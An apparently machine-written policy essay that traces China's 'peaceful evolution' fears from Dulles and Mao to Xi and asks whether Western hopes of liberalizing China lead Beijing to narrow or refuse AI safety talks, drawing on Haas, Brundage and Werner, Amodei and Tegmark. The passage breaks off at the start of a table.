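# Chinese fears of "peaceful evolution" and the scope of AI safety talks

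## What "peaceful evolution" means, and how cooperation is supposed to spread

Peaceful evolution (*heping yanbian*) is the Chinese Communist Party's name for a strategy it attributes to Western governments, especially the United States, of ending socialist rule gradually from within, without war. Party leaders have used the phrase since the late 1950s. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Chinese political writing, notes in its glossary that descriptions of the threat have changed over the decades, but they usually include economic pressure, ideological subversion and active support for disaffected Chinese. On this view, a trade agreement, legal training program or student exchange can serve the same end as an army, because each brings Chinese citizens under foreign influence.

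The phrase is relevant to artificial intelligence because the United States and China have held official talks on AI since 2024. A central subject for such talks is AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Some Western supporters of cooperation hope for more than safety. They expect narrow technical work to build trust and widen the agenda, and they think a China that cooperates widely will become more liberal in time. Whether public statements of this hope lead Beijing to keep talks narrow, or to stay away, depends partly on how Chinese leaders have understood such statements in the past.

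Several newer terms are related to peaceful evolution. A color revolution is a mass movement that topples a government and that Beijing and Moscow attribute to Western backing. The name comes from uprisings in former Soviet republics, such as Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003 and Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004. "Hostile forces" is the party's collective label for the people, foreign and Chinese, whom it suspects of working against its rule. "Political security" is the official term for the safety of party rule and the socialist system, which the party believes these people threaten. The Center for Strategic Translation treats this vocabulary as a modern framing of the old fear. But peaceful evolution can take a generation rather than the weeks of a color revolution, and it requires no crowd, only enough officials, students and engineers who come to think differently. A technical dialogue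 about AI is unlikely to cause a street uprising but could more plausibly contribute to this slower change, so the older term fits the subject better.

### What Dulles said

John Foster Dulles, secretary of state under President Eisenhower from 1953 to 1959, rejected the argument that America had to roll back communism by force. The Center for Strategic Translation quotes him telling senators in January 1953 that the peoples under Soviet rule could gain their freedom by a "process short of war".

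Dulles applied the idea to China at length in a televised speech in San Francisco on June 28, 1957, which appears in the diplomatic record as the State Department's *Our Policies Toward Communism in China* (1957). He argued that Communist rule in China was "a passing and not a perpetual phase", and that Americans owed it to themselves and to the Chinese people to help it pass. He said Washington would open trade and cultural relations with Beijing, recognize it diplomatically, or stop opposing a part for it in the United Nations if doing so would hasten that passing, but he judged that none of these steps would. The experience of countries that already dealt with Beijing had convinced him that contact would not improve matters inside China and would probably make them worse.

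Dulles, the American secretary of state, had thus told a national audience that the United States would use exchange with China to end communist rule if exchange could achieve that. By his own account, Beijing was eager for cultural exchange at the time and Washington declined it. Because Dulles declared a liberalizing purpose but offered no exchange, the episode is little evidence of how Beijing treats an offer that comes with such a purpose.

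On December 4, 1958, Dulles explained to the California State Chamber of Commerce why he expected communism to change. In the excerpts that Time printed, he argued that a communist state cannot build a modern economy without educating its people, and that educated people see through Marxism, resist conformity, and want more consumer goods. Such pressures were "bound to alter the character of the Communist regimes", especially if those regimes won no great victories abroad. By denying them such victories, he said, American policy "accelerates the evolution" toward governments that look after their own people instead of pursuing conquest. He repeated the point about education to a Senate committee in January 1959, in testimony that survives in the CIA's files.

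In this account, domestic forces drive the change. Outsiders contribute military deterrence, help for poor non-communist countries and a good example. Time's excerpts include nothing about exchange programs or money for dissidents. Dulles also expected containment, the policy of holding a rival back, to speed political change.

In "The Role of Law in Peace", a speech to the New York State Bar Association on January 31, 1959, John Foster Dulles proposed that nations replace force with justice and law. Of all his statements, this one came closest to an offer of cooperation. He added that giving up force would mean peaceful change rather than preserving the status quo.

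### Mao's reading of the speeches

Most of what historians know about Mao Zedong's response comes from his colleague Bo Yibo, who became finance minister after the revolution of 1949 and later one of the party's most powerful elders. *Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'* (Bo 1991) begins in late 1958, shortly after Dulles had predicted to a BBC interviewer that the Russian and Chinese kind of communism would change. On November 30, Mao told a gathering of regional party directors that Dulles was a man of schemes who really steered American policy, and that one had to read his speeches word by word with an English dictionary. He wanted provincial party committees to assign officials to read *Cankao ziliao* (Reference Material), an internal digest of the foreign press. Dulles prompted this instruction, but it covered the whole digest and did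 not order the provinces to study Dulles himself.

In November 1959, before a small meeting in Hangzhou, Mao asked his secretary, Lin Ke, to find the speeches on peaceful evolution by Dulles, who had died that May. Lin chose three texts: the California address, testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 28, 1959, and the speech to the New York lawyers. Mao had read all three before. He reread them, told Lin what he thought, and had him write a commentary to introduce each one. The participants, including Premier Zhou Enlai, received the speeches and commentaries as a set.

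Lin wrote in the first commentary that the United States did not intend to give up its policy of force and wanted to add a "peaceful conquest strategy" of infiltration and subversion. In the second, he wrote that the Americans hoped to restore capitalism in the Soviet Union through corruption after failing to do so through war. The third dealt with the proposal to replace force with law. Lin and Mao attributed the proposal to weakness. They thought the United States was too isolated to risk a world war and had therefore adopted "a more deceptive tactic" for the same aggression.

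Mao discussed the law speech again at a meeting on November 12. He said Dulles wanted to abandon war and emphasize law and justice, but had also said that this would bring a peaceful change. Bo's text records laughter here. "Change whom peacefully?" Mao asked, and answered that Dulles meant countries like China. He said the Americans wanted to keep their own order and change the Chinese system.

Dulles had said explicitly that renouncing force would serve change, and Mao interpreted the offer by that stated purpose. This is the earliest and clearest case of a Chinese leader reading a cooperative proposal as an attack because of what its author hoped it would achieve. It doesn't show whether Mao would also have distrusted the proposal if Dulles had not mentioned change.

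The timing also suggests that American statements alone don't explain Chinese alarm. According to Bo, Mao paid full attention to what Dulles said in 1953 but did not raise the danger of peaceful evolution then, when the Korean War was over and the economy was growing fast. He raised it six years later, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, revolts had broken out in Poland and Hungary, and Moscow had canceled its help with China's nuclear program. In the summer of 1959, Mao's defense minister, Peng Dehuai, had also criticized the Great Leap Forward, Mao's program of forced industrialization and collective farming. Dulles had been making much the same prediction all along, but Mao became alarmed when communists in Moscow, and then in his own Politburo, seemed to confirm it.

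Two documents from the following months independently support the core of Bo's account. Mao (1959), in *Outline for a Speech on the International Situation*, listed two enemy tactics, both under "the flag of peace". One was to build missiles and bases and prepare for war. The other was to use "cultural intercourse and personnel exchange" to eliminate socialism by corrosion (*fushi*). Mao thus described exchange itself as a means of attacking socialism, which goes beyond what Dulles had proposed for China. Dulles had doubted that cultural exchange with Beijing was worth having. Most of the outline, however, concerns Khrushchev and the Soviet party, and Mao's remarks on the Americans take up a few lines at the start.

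The other document is a speech that Kang Sheng, an alternate member of the Politburo, gave to the Warsaw Pact governments in Moscow on February 4, 1960. He told them that American leaders were "even dreaming of a so-called 'peaceful evolution'" in the socialist countries. Beijing published the speech in English that spring in *Two Tactics, One Aim*, a pamphlet from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs. The title sums up the doctrine that American talk of peace and American preparation for war have a single purpose. Yet in the same speech Kang welcomed the coming East–West summit and supported universal disarmament, though he warned that no disarmament agreement would bind China unless China formally took part and signed it.

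### Deng in 1989, and how far to trust Bo

The concept outlived Mao and returned to the center of party politics in 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Late that year Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, said that Western countries were "staging a third world war without gunsmoke" (or "without smoke or gunpowder", in the Center for Strategic Translation's version). He explained that they wanted to bring about the peaceful evolution of socialist countries toward capitalism.

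Deng still favored maintaining relations with the supposed aggressor. Deng (1989), in *Sino-American relations must be improved*, told President George H. W. Bush's special envoy on December 10 that the two countries must eventually mend relations and that both wanted to solve their problems quickly.

Others in the party wanted a harder line. *Deng's Last Campaign* (MacFarquhar, 1992) described a split between Deng Xiaoping, who saw radical economic reform and opening to the world as the only way to escape the fate of the Soviet party, and the party elder Chen Yun, who blamed capitalist practices and foreign influence for undermining communist rule. Chen's follower Deng Liqun proposed giving the party "two centers", the second being a class struggle against peaceful evolution. The campaign ended quietly under the influence of Deng Xiaoping's 1992 tour of southern China, according to the editor's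 note to Xu's essay on its origins, *1991年“反和平演变”的高层决策* (roughly, "The high-level decisions behind the 1991 campaign against peaceful evolution"). Later party texts continued to use the campaign's vocabulary.

There is reason to be cautious about Bo's memoirs, which date from these years. The first volume came out in 1991, at the height of the campaign. The chapter on peaceful evolution is often dated to 1991 too, but the historian Qiang Zhai translated it for the Cold War International History Project's *The Cold War in Asia* (1995) from the second volume, which appeared in 1993, when the campaign was over. Bo may still have written it with the campaign in mind. The chapter's title pairs preventing peaceful evolution with training "successors to the revolutionary cause", and an elder who wanted to teach that lesson had a motive to present Mao as far-sighted.

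Zhai warns that Bo was "not a disinterested writer" and that his judgments follow the party's official 1981 verdict on its own history. Zhai still values the memoirs because Bo worked with documents from the party's central archives and quotes statements by Mao that appear nowhere else.

Other records support some of Bo's claims better than others. Bo writes that Khrushchev vehemently attacked China during his talks with Eisenhower at Camp David in September 1959, but Zhai points out that in the American record Khrushchev defended China's position on Taiwan. Bo seems more reliable on Dulles, whom he quotes, without a date, as calling Chinese communism a fading phenomenon whose disappearance America should assist. Zhai could not find the source, but it is very probably the "passing phase" sentence from Dulles's 1957 speech in San Francisco, translated into Chinese and back into English. The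 evidence for the remarks and laughter at Hangzhou is Bo's word and the archives he used. The suspicion of peaceful contact is better documented, since Mao's outline and Kang's speech both express it.

The Center for Strategic Translation's quotation from the first Hangzhou commentary needs correcting. The Center gives the phrase as a "peaceful evolution" strategy and presents the words as Mao's. Zhai's translation, which the Center cites, has "peaceful conquest strategy", and Bo names Lin Ke as the writer. The difference is small, because Bo also reports Mao using "peaceful evolution" at the meeting itself. But it suggests that the slogan had not yet settled into its final form in November 1959. Three months later, Kang was still using "peaceful evolution" alongside a "strategy to win victory by peace".

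### Functionalism and spillover

Western supporters of cooperation have their own theory of how contact between states builds on itself. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, set it out in 1943 in *A Working Peace System*. His approach, functionalism, starts with a practical need that several countries share, such as shipping or disease control. He thought plans for world government were wrong to start with constitutions and sovereignty, where states disagree most. Under functionalism, governments create an agency for a shared task and give it only the powers that task requires. If the agency works, related needs become clear and other agencies form to meet them. Eventually, people rely on so many common services that war between their countries becomes hard to contemplate, even though nobody has asked their governments to surrender sovereignty all at once. The approach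 suits rivals because two governments can run a quarantine system together without approving of each other's politics.

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, found this too automatic. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbors had placed their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. He used "spillover" to describe how integration in one sector created pressure for integration in others. Part of the pressure was technical. A common market in steel means little if railways charge more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel, so the members had to deal with freight rates too. But Haas's account centered on the companies, trade unions and political parties that worked out what they stood to gain from the new arrangements, organized across borders, and pressed both their own governments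 and the joint authority to go further. Some had opposed the Community at first but changed their minds out of self-interest. Haas argued that such groups in time shift their expectations, and eventually their loyalties, toward the new central authority.

That mechanism depends on groups that can decide for themselves what their interests are and lobby for them, against their government if necessary. In a 1961 article, Haas listed a pluralistic society among the conditions that had made integration work in Western Europe, and he expected the process to work poorly in regions without one. One-party states restrict such independent groups. In China, the party supervises trade unions, business associations, universities and scientific societies, and it monitors their foreign ties. A Chinese AI laboratory may want more cooperation with foreign colleagues, and may say so through official channels,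 but it has very little room to build a coalition and campaign for a change of policy.

The International Labour Organization, which Haas studied in a later book, faced an earlier version of this problem. It gives separate votes to governments, employers and workers. When the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers objected that its "employers" were state managers who answered to the same authority as its government delegates. The Soviet Union took part in the organization's work for decades, but the independence of its delegates remained in dispute.

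Even among democracies, spillover is only a tendency. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the European Community's councils for about half a year rather than accept more joint authority. Haas later conceded that he had underestimated leaders like him.

Haas used spillover to explain how authority moves from states to common institutions. He did not claim that cooperation turns a dictatorship into a democracy, and all six members of the Coal and Steel Community were democracies when they joined. Anyone who expects AI safety talks to liberalize China is adding a further step, in which contact, education and prosperity lead people to demand freedom, an idea closer to Dulles's than to Haas's. A person can consistently believe that talks about AI accidents will grow into talks about other AI risks while doubting that they will affect how China is governed.

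The party has little reason to respect the distinction. Haas describes integration as a process in which scientists and officials shift some of their loyalty to an international body. To a party that claims all of their loyalty, that shift is a loss that can fairly be called "corrosion". Spillover can therefore look threatening from Beijing even when nobody involved intends to change the regime.

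It is also not obvious that political aims have to stay unspoken. When the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the coal and steel plan in 1950, he called it a first step toward a European federation. Five governments still joined France, while Britain stayed out because it would not accept a supranational authority in advance. The five could accept Schuman's aim because it meant sharing power, but a declared hope for political change in China would be harder for the ruling party to accept because the party would lose power.

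### The question, and three ways for Beijing to respond

Beijing may treat an offer of AI safety talks differently if its sponsors have said in public that cooperation should, or will, make China more liberal. Testing this directly would require two offers with the same agenda, participants and background relations, only one of which came from such sponsors. Nobody can run that comparison, so the evidence has to come from cases in which other things changed as well.

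The answer also depends on what counts as a difference. The scope of a dialogue consists of the range of subjects it covers and how far each side opens its institutions to the other. If Beijing doesn't accept the offer as it stands, its main options are to restrict the subjects, the institutional access, or both.

- **Refusing talks.** Beijing declines the invitation, suspends meetings or lets a channel lapse.
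- **Keeping talks narrow.** Beijing takes part but confines the agenda to a few subjects, such as warnings about accidents, and leaves out anything that touches the party's control at home.
- **Accepting wide talks under close supervision.** Beijing agrees to many subjects, while the party selects the delegates, approves their contacts and controls what they may share.

Refusing talks gives up all their possible benefits. Narrow talks may still prevent an accident, but they leave some dangers with no forum for discussion. Supervised talks could serve safety rather well, since a warning about a dangerous system is useful even if the official who passes it on can't speak freely about politics. But they would do almost nothing to produce spillover in Haas's sense, because the Chinese participants could not act as an independent interest.

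They also differ in how easy they are to detect. A canceled meeting makes the news, often with an official reason, but a subject that never reached the agenda leaves no record, and it may be missing as much because of American reluctance to share technology as because of Chinese fear of subversion. An observer who counts only meetings and topics can mistake supervision for openness. Kang in 1960 and Deng in 1989 both accused the West of peaceful evolution while seeking agreements or better relations with it, so looking only for refusals would probably understate whatever effect declared hopes have.

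## The case that declared hopes make Beijing narrow or refuse talks

The most direct answer is that declaring hopes for political change in China narrows the talks. If party leaders expect foreign contact to weaken their rule, they will pay attention to what foreign sponsors say the contact is for and allow more or less of it accordingly. In that case, a sponsor who announces that AI safety talks will make China freer gives Beijing a reason to shorten the agenda, keep foreigners out of its laboratories, or refuse to attend.

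### Brundage and Werner on reassurance

In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner make a broader argument that supports this answer. They start from the premise that the United States cannot keep powerful AI to itself. Export controls on chips have slowed China, they write, but only delay its development of very capable systems, because it has enough skilled engineers and will eventually get the computing power. The United States also cannot rely on outspending China forever, since a tenfold increase in computing power yields much less than a tenfold gain in performance. Americans will therefore have to live with Chinese AI, and with the consequences if someone uses it to design a pathogen or if its developers lose control of it.

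From this, Brundage and Werner conclude that Washington should try to convince Beijing that it does not mean to destabilize the party's authority. Chinese leaders who believed this would have more room to take precautions. Leaders who saw American AI as a threat to their rule might instead, they write, cut corners on safety, merge the Chinese industry around one national champion, or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. They name "stirring up dissent within China" as a use of AI that would feed this fear. As of April 2025, they judged that Beijing did not yet see AI as a matter of the party's survival.

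They also saw an opportunity in Trump's foreign policy. Washington's defense of a liberal international order had long caused friction with China over issues such as human rights. If the administration cared less about that order and more about deals, the two countries might find it easier to agree on individual policies against catastrophic risks.

Brundage and Werner worry mostly about how fast and carelessly China builds AI, and less about how many subjects it will discuss. They cite no Chinese official who turned down a proposal because of its sponsors' political hopes. Their Cold War precedents also give some support to the other side. For checking AI commitments, they suggest following the model of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1982 President Reagan had told the British Parliament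 that freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history". Soviet leaders accepted American instruments at a secret site despite his open hope for the end of Soviet communism. A defender of Brundage and Werner could answer that Mikhail Gorbachev was by then reforming the Soviet system himself and had less to fear from such talk than China's leaders do.

### How a statement could change Beijing's choice

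A declared hope could narrow talks by changing what Chinese leaders believe about a foreign sponsor's motives. They can't observe those motives, so they infer them from behavior, including public statements. If people who want to end party rule are more likely to declare such a hope than people who only want to prevent accidents, then hearing it should make Beijing think it more likely that the talks are meant for subversion. Mao reasoned this way when he took Dulles's proposal to replace force with law as a plan to change China. A sponsor who only predicts that contact will liberalize China, without calling this the aim, can have the same effect, because the party learns that an informed foreigner expects the contact to endanger it.

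Chinese officials who oppose wider talks could also use the statement against colleagues who favor them. Suppose that the science ministry wants joint work on testing AI models and the security services do not. The security officials have to persuade their superiors that a technical project is politically dangerous, which is hard to show from an agenda about test methods. A published statement by an American sponsor that such projects will open China up would give them evidence. It would also raise the personal risk for officials who defend the project, since they would look naive or disloyal for supporting something its own backers had described as a means of political change. The advocates of wider talks may then stop speaking up, even if nobody has changed their mind about American intentions.

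No public record shows Chinese security officials using a declared hope in this way against AI talks, though Beijing rarely publishes its internal arguments. The mechanism is an inference from how bureaucracies argue. The security services do take an interest in AI security. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

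Whose words matter depends on how Beijing uses them. If it is estimating American intentions, a president's remark should count for far more than a private citizen's essay. If officials are looking for a text to quote against talks, an essay by a well-known executive may serve just as well, and they can still quote it years after the author has changed his mind.

### An illustrative example

A calculation shows when a change in belief would alter Beijing's choice. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let *p* be the probability Beijing assigns to its partner seeking subversion. Beijing's net gain is 4 − 2*p* from narrow talks, 7 − 10*p* from medium talks, 9 − 30*p* from wide talks and zero from refusing. The first number in each formula is the benefit of talking, and the number multiplied by *p* is the damage a subverter could do. Both rise as talks widen, but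 the damage rises faster. Beijing therefore does best with wide talks when *p* is below 0.1, medium talks when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.375, and narrow talks when *p* is higher.

Suppose that a partner who seeks subversion declares the hope of a liberal China with probability 0.6, and any other partner does so with probability 0.2. The others might declare it because they sincerely expect it, or because it helps them win support at home. Suppose also that Beijing starts with a probability *p* of 0.3 that a partner seeks subversion. Out of 100 such partners, 30 are subverters, of whom 18 declare the hope. Of the other 70, 14 declare it. Since 18 of the 32 who declare it are subverters, a declaration raises *p* to about 0.56. Of the 68 who stay silent, 12 are subverters, so silence lowers *p* to about 0.18.

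| Beijing's choice | Starts at 0.3, hears silence (*p* = 0.176) | Starts at 0.3, hears a declaration (*p* = 0.563) | Starts at 0.9, hears silence (*p* = 0.818) | Starts at 0.9, hears a declaration (*p* = 0.964) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow talks | 3.6 | **2.9** | **2.4** | **2.1** |
| Medium talks | **5.2** | 1.4 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Wide talks | 3.7 | −7.9 | −15.5 | −19.9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

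With a starting belief of 0.3, the declaration turns medium talks into narrow ones. With a starting belief of 0.9, Beijing chooses narrow talks whether or not the sponsor declares its hopes. On these numbers, the case for discretion depends on Beijing being undecided, because a declaration changes the outcome only for starting beliefs between about 0.04 and 0.55. Below that range, Beijing trusts its partner enough to hold wide talks despite a declaration, and above it, Beijing is too suspicious for anything but narrow talks, even if the sponsor stays silent.

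Beijing never does best by refusing in the example, because narrow talks still bring it a gain of 2 when it is certain that its partner is a subverter. Refusal could be the best choice only if talking did Beijing some further harm. Suppose that meeting the Americans at all reduces Beijing's gain by 3, whatever the scope of the talks. Narrow talks are then worth 1 − 2*p*, which is negative once *p* passes 0.5. The declaration that led to narrow talks before would now lead Beijing to refuse, while silence would still lead to medium talks.

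Such a harm need not involve subversion. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. If Beijing thought that narrow talks were the first step to such an agreement, they could leave it worse off than no talks, even with a partner who had no political designs. Refusing could also be the better choice if the narrow talks themselves exposed something valuable, such as the identity of engineers whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit. The damage from a subverter would then be much larger than 2.

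The most important assumption is that subverters declare their hopes three times as often as others do. If both groups declared them equally often, Beijing would learn nothing from a declaration. A competent subverter might well keep quiet, in which case an open statement would be a mild sign of innocence. Beijing has some grounds for assuming that subverters declare their hopes more often, since American politicians need public support and often announce their aims, as Dulles did on television. But that reasoning applies to people who run foreign policy, and the assumption is less obviously true of the executives and researchers who talk most about AI safety.

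### What Amodei hopes for

The best-known recent statement of hope for political change through AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how AI might improve the world if things go well. In the section on peace and government, he wrote that American policymakers had once believed free trade would liberalize China as it grew richer, and that this "very much didn't happen". He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy by itself either, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance.

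Amodei's best guess was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting the hardware. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its effort to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up competition with the democracies and accepting the same bargain. The optimistic result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

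He then turned to politics inside authoritarian countries. Democracies with the best AI could provide channels of information that autocracies would be technically unable to block or monitor. Better health and education would also make people less inclined to support authoritarian leaders. Uncensored AI could help citizens organize. Amodei's example was Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević in 2000 and has since written about how to break a dictator's hold on people. An AI version of Popović in everyone's pocket, Amodei wrote, could be "a wind at the backs of dissidents and reformers across the world". Historians often count the Serbian uprising as the forerunner of the color revolutions, so it's hard to think of an example that would alarm the party more. The passage doesn't name China, but Amodei had opened the section with China's failure to liberalize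 and a "resurgent authoritarian bloc".

At least one sympathetic reader, the political scientist Anders Corr, applied it to China. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, which appeared in a journal he publishes, Corr (2025) welcomed the essay as a new strategy for peaceful democratization. He proposed offering China the civilian benefits of AI on condition that it end its aggression toward Taiwan and other neighbors. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens who had learned about democracy could build a movement strong enough to win reforms. He wanted the G7 and NATO to set up a task force to carry this out within months. Corr speaks for no government, but a Chinese official looking for evidence of peaceful evolution would find it stated plainly in his article.

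Amodei's plan is closer to Dulles's than to the engagement policy of the 1990s. Both men expected education, prosperity and outside pressure to wear down authoritarian rule, and neither relied on cooperation with Beijing. Amodei hopes a democratic coalition's lead in AI will bring change, and safety talks with China play no part in how he expects that to happen.

This weakens the inference from his essay to the scope of talks. Beijing might well conclude from it that influential Americans want to end party rule, and *p* might rise for any American partner. But narrowing the agenda of a safety dialogue would do nothing to stop an AI service that Chinese censors cannot block. The natural defenses against Amodei's scenario are better censorship and an AI industry strong enough to deny the democracies their lead. A declared hope of his kind should therefore mainly push China to race, which is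 what Brundage and Werner fear. (They also reject his strategy for another reason, because they think a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI is unattainable.)

### Tegmark's reply

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, answered Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that if the West tries to win a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at essentially all mental work, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety to win. He called this a "suicide race" because researchers are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but he argued that both countries would lose this race if either one finished it. He predicted that it would bring an eternal *1984* with a nonhuman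 Big Brother instead of an eternal 1991.

Tegmark doesn't object to the wish for a democratic China. He says his argument holds whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. On his account, a coalition that pursued the same lead without mentioning democracy would provoke the same race.

His alternative also depends less on Beijing's trust. Each country would adopt binding safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any controllable AI tool that met the standards, but they could not deploy general intelligence until they had shown quantitatively that they could control it. The United States and China would harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow only after each had adopted its own standards. Suspicion of American motives could still spoil those negotiations, but by then much of the safety benefit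 would be in place without either country having had to open a laboratory to the other.

### From the dissidents to the offer of coordination

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) was more explicit about China. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He denied any animus toward the country and said he supported "the many brave dissidents within China". He argued that democracies should use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raised the stronger possibility that people could no longer accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists.

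Helping intelligence services to weaken a government from within is close to what the party means by peaceful evolution. But Amodei, again, didn't tie this aim to any talks. He wrote that if the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them to stop. His plan was to deny them chips and let the democracies use the resulting lead to work more carefully. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and set off a spiral of escalation. Like Tegmark's, this criticism is about hostility and arms, and it would also apply to a purely military rivalry.

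A policy paper that Anthropic released in May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, made the more limited claim that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* judged that the timing was no coincidence. A demand to write the rules is unwelcome in Beijing, but it concerns who leads internationally, and a government could make it without any interest in how China is ruled.

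By September Amodei had changed his mind about seeking an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible and with close attention to checking compliance. He also wrote that AI could "usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom", so one prominent sponsor had offered cooperation and expressed a hope for democracy in the same essay. He still attached the hope to the technology and not to the coordination, but this is the closest any recent case comes to the one in question.

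Beijing responded to the essay within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, according to ABC News, that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Amodei had given them plenty to object to, since he also asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. In the reported remarks, neither the spokesman nor the newspaper complained of subversion or mentioned democracy. They may have avoided the subject because repeating a foreigner's hopes for Chinese democracy in the state press would publicize them. Still, if a declared hope were the main obstacle, these responses would probably show some sign of it.

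A reaction from inside the Chinese AI industry that same weekend was also about something else, the prospect of an American monopoly. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu feared a future in which a few companies hold most resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. One engineer's post can't represent Chinese opinion.

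Some critics think Amodei's language alone rules out an agreement. In a letter published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci wrote that it was unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to join talks. He recommended talking about shared vulnerability instead. However, the study he relied on found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, which is more relevant to Western voters than to the Politburo. An insult also differs from a declared hope, since a sponsor can call China autocratic and be content for it to stay that way, or speak of it warmly while hoping that it changes.

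### What advocates of talks say they want

Amodei's hopes depend on a lead in AI. The most direct test of this view would be someone declaring a hope that safety talks themselves will make China more liberal. A brief search found nobody who has said this in public. Someone may have said it on a panel or a podcast, but the published case for talks is based on other reasons.

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to look for common ground. Its stated purpose was effective global governance and responsible development of AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) weighed the benefits of engagement against the danger of passing on American technology. According to RAND, even a technical lead of a few months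 could matter, so nontechnical subjects carry less risk. RAND did not count political change in China as a benefit or a cost.

A Carnegie Endowment article (2024) went further in the direction that Brundage and Werner would later recommend. It proposed "carefully scoped" talks between Britain and China on AI that criminals or terrorists might misuse or that might escape control, where it argued the two countries' security interests coincided. It treated human rights as a sensitive matter that any rethinking of British policy was unlikely to touch. In this case a Western advocate proposed narrow talks from the start, before Beijing had any occasion to narrow them.

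Some advocates may privately hope for more and keep quiet because they accept the argument for discretion. Their silence would then be a result of the effect in question, and it couldn't show how Beijing would have reacted if they had declared those hopes. The simpler explanation is that most advocates want to prevent disasters and, like Amodei, no longer believe that contact liberalizes China.

Chinese scholars who favor the talks do warn Americans about how they frame the discussions. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) states that Beijing has consistently asked for "substantive technical engagement rather than politicized discussions". "Politicized" could equally refer to liberalizing aims, export controls or accusations of theft. Another CISS article more specifically attributes the narrowing space for cooperation to Washington's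 habit of treating China exclusively as a strategic rival in AI.

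## The case that Beijing expects subversion whatever outsiders say

In the illustrative example, Beijing was already convinced of American hostility, so it chose narrow talks whether or not its partner declared a hope. Some students of the party's security doctrine would say this is close to the real situation. The party has built suspicion of Western contact into its doctrine, laws and offices, so Chinese leaders learn little from a declared hope that they don't already assume, and they place little more trust in a partner who tactfully keeps quiet.

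According to the Center for Strategic Translation, party leaders from Mao to the present have argued that Western powers are inherently averse to any great power outside the liberal capitalist world. If hostility follows from the American system, one American's published hopes are irrelevant. Promises about motives also cannot remove the danger if contact by itself weakens people's loyalty to the party.

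The party's suspicion of American subversion is older than Dulles's speeches. In a column for The Washington Times (2013), Miles Yu quotes Mao complaining in 1949 that the United States specialized in "spiritual aggression" through religious, charitable and cultural work. But Mao was replying to a State Department white paper in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said he hoped China's "democratic individualism" would reassert itself, so even in this early case we can't tell how much of the suspicion was the party's own conviction and how much was a reaction to what Acheson had said.

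### Four texts, 2013 to 2025

Four sources from Xi Jinping's time as party leader, which began in November 2012, set out the suspicion in detail. The first is a confidential circular on ideology known as Document No. 9, which ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) gives in English. The second is "Silent Contest", a 92-minute film from the army's National Defense University. Huang (2013) described its contents and reception in *'Silent Contest' silenced*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*. The third is a law, translated as DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), and the fourth is a government white paper, Foreign Languages Press' *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025).

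| Text | Issuer | Audience | Suspected channels of subversion |
|---|---|---|---|
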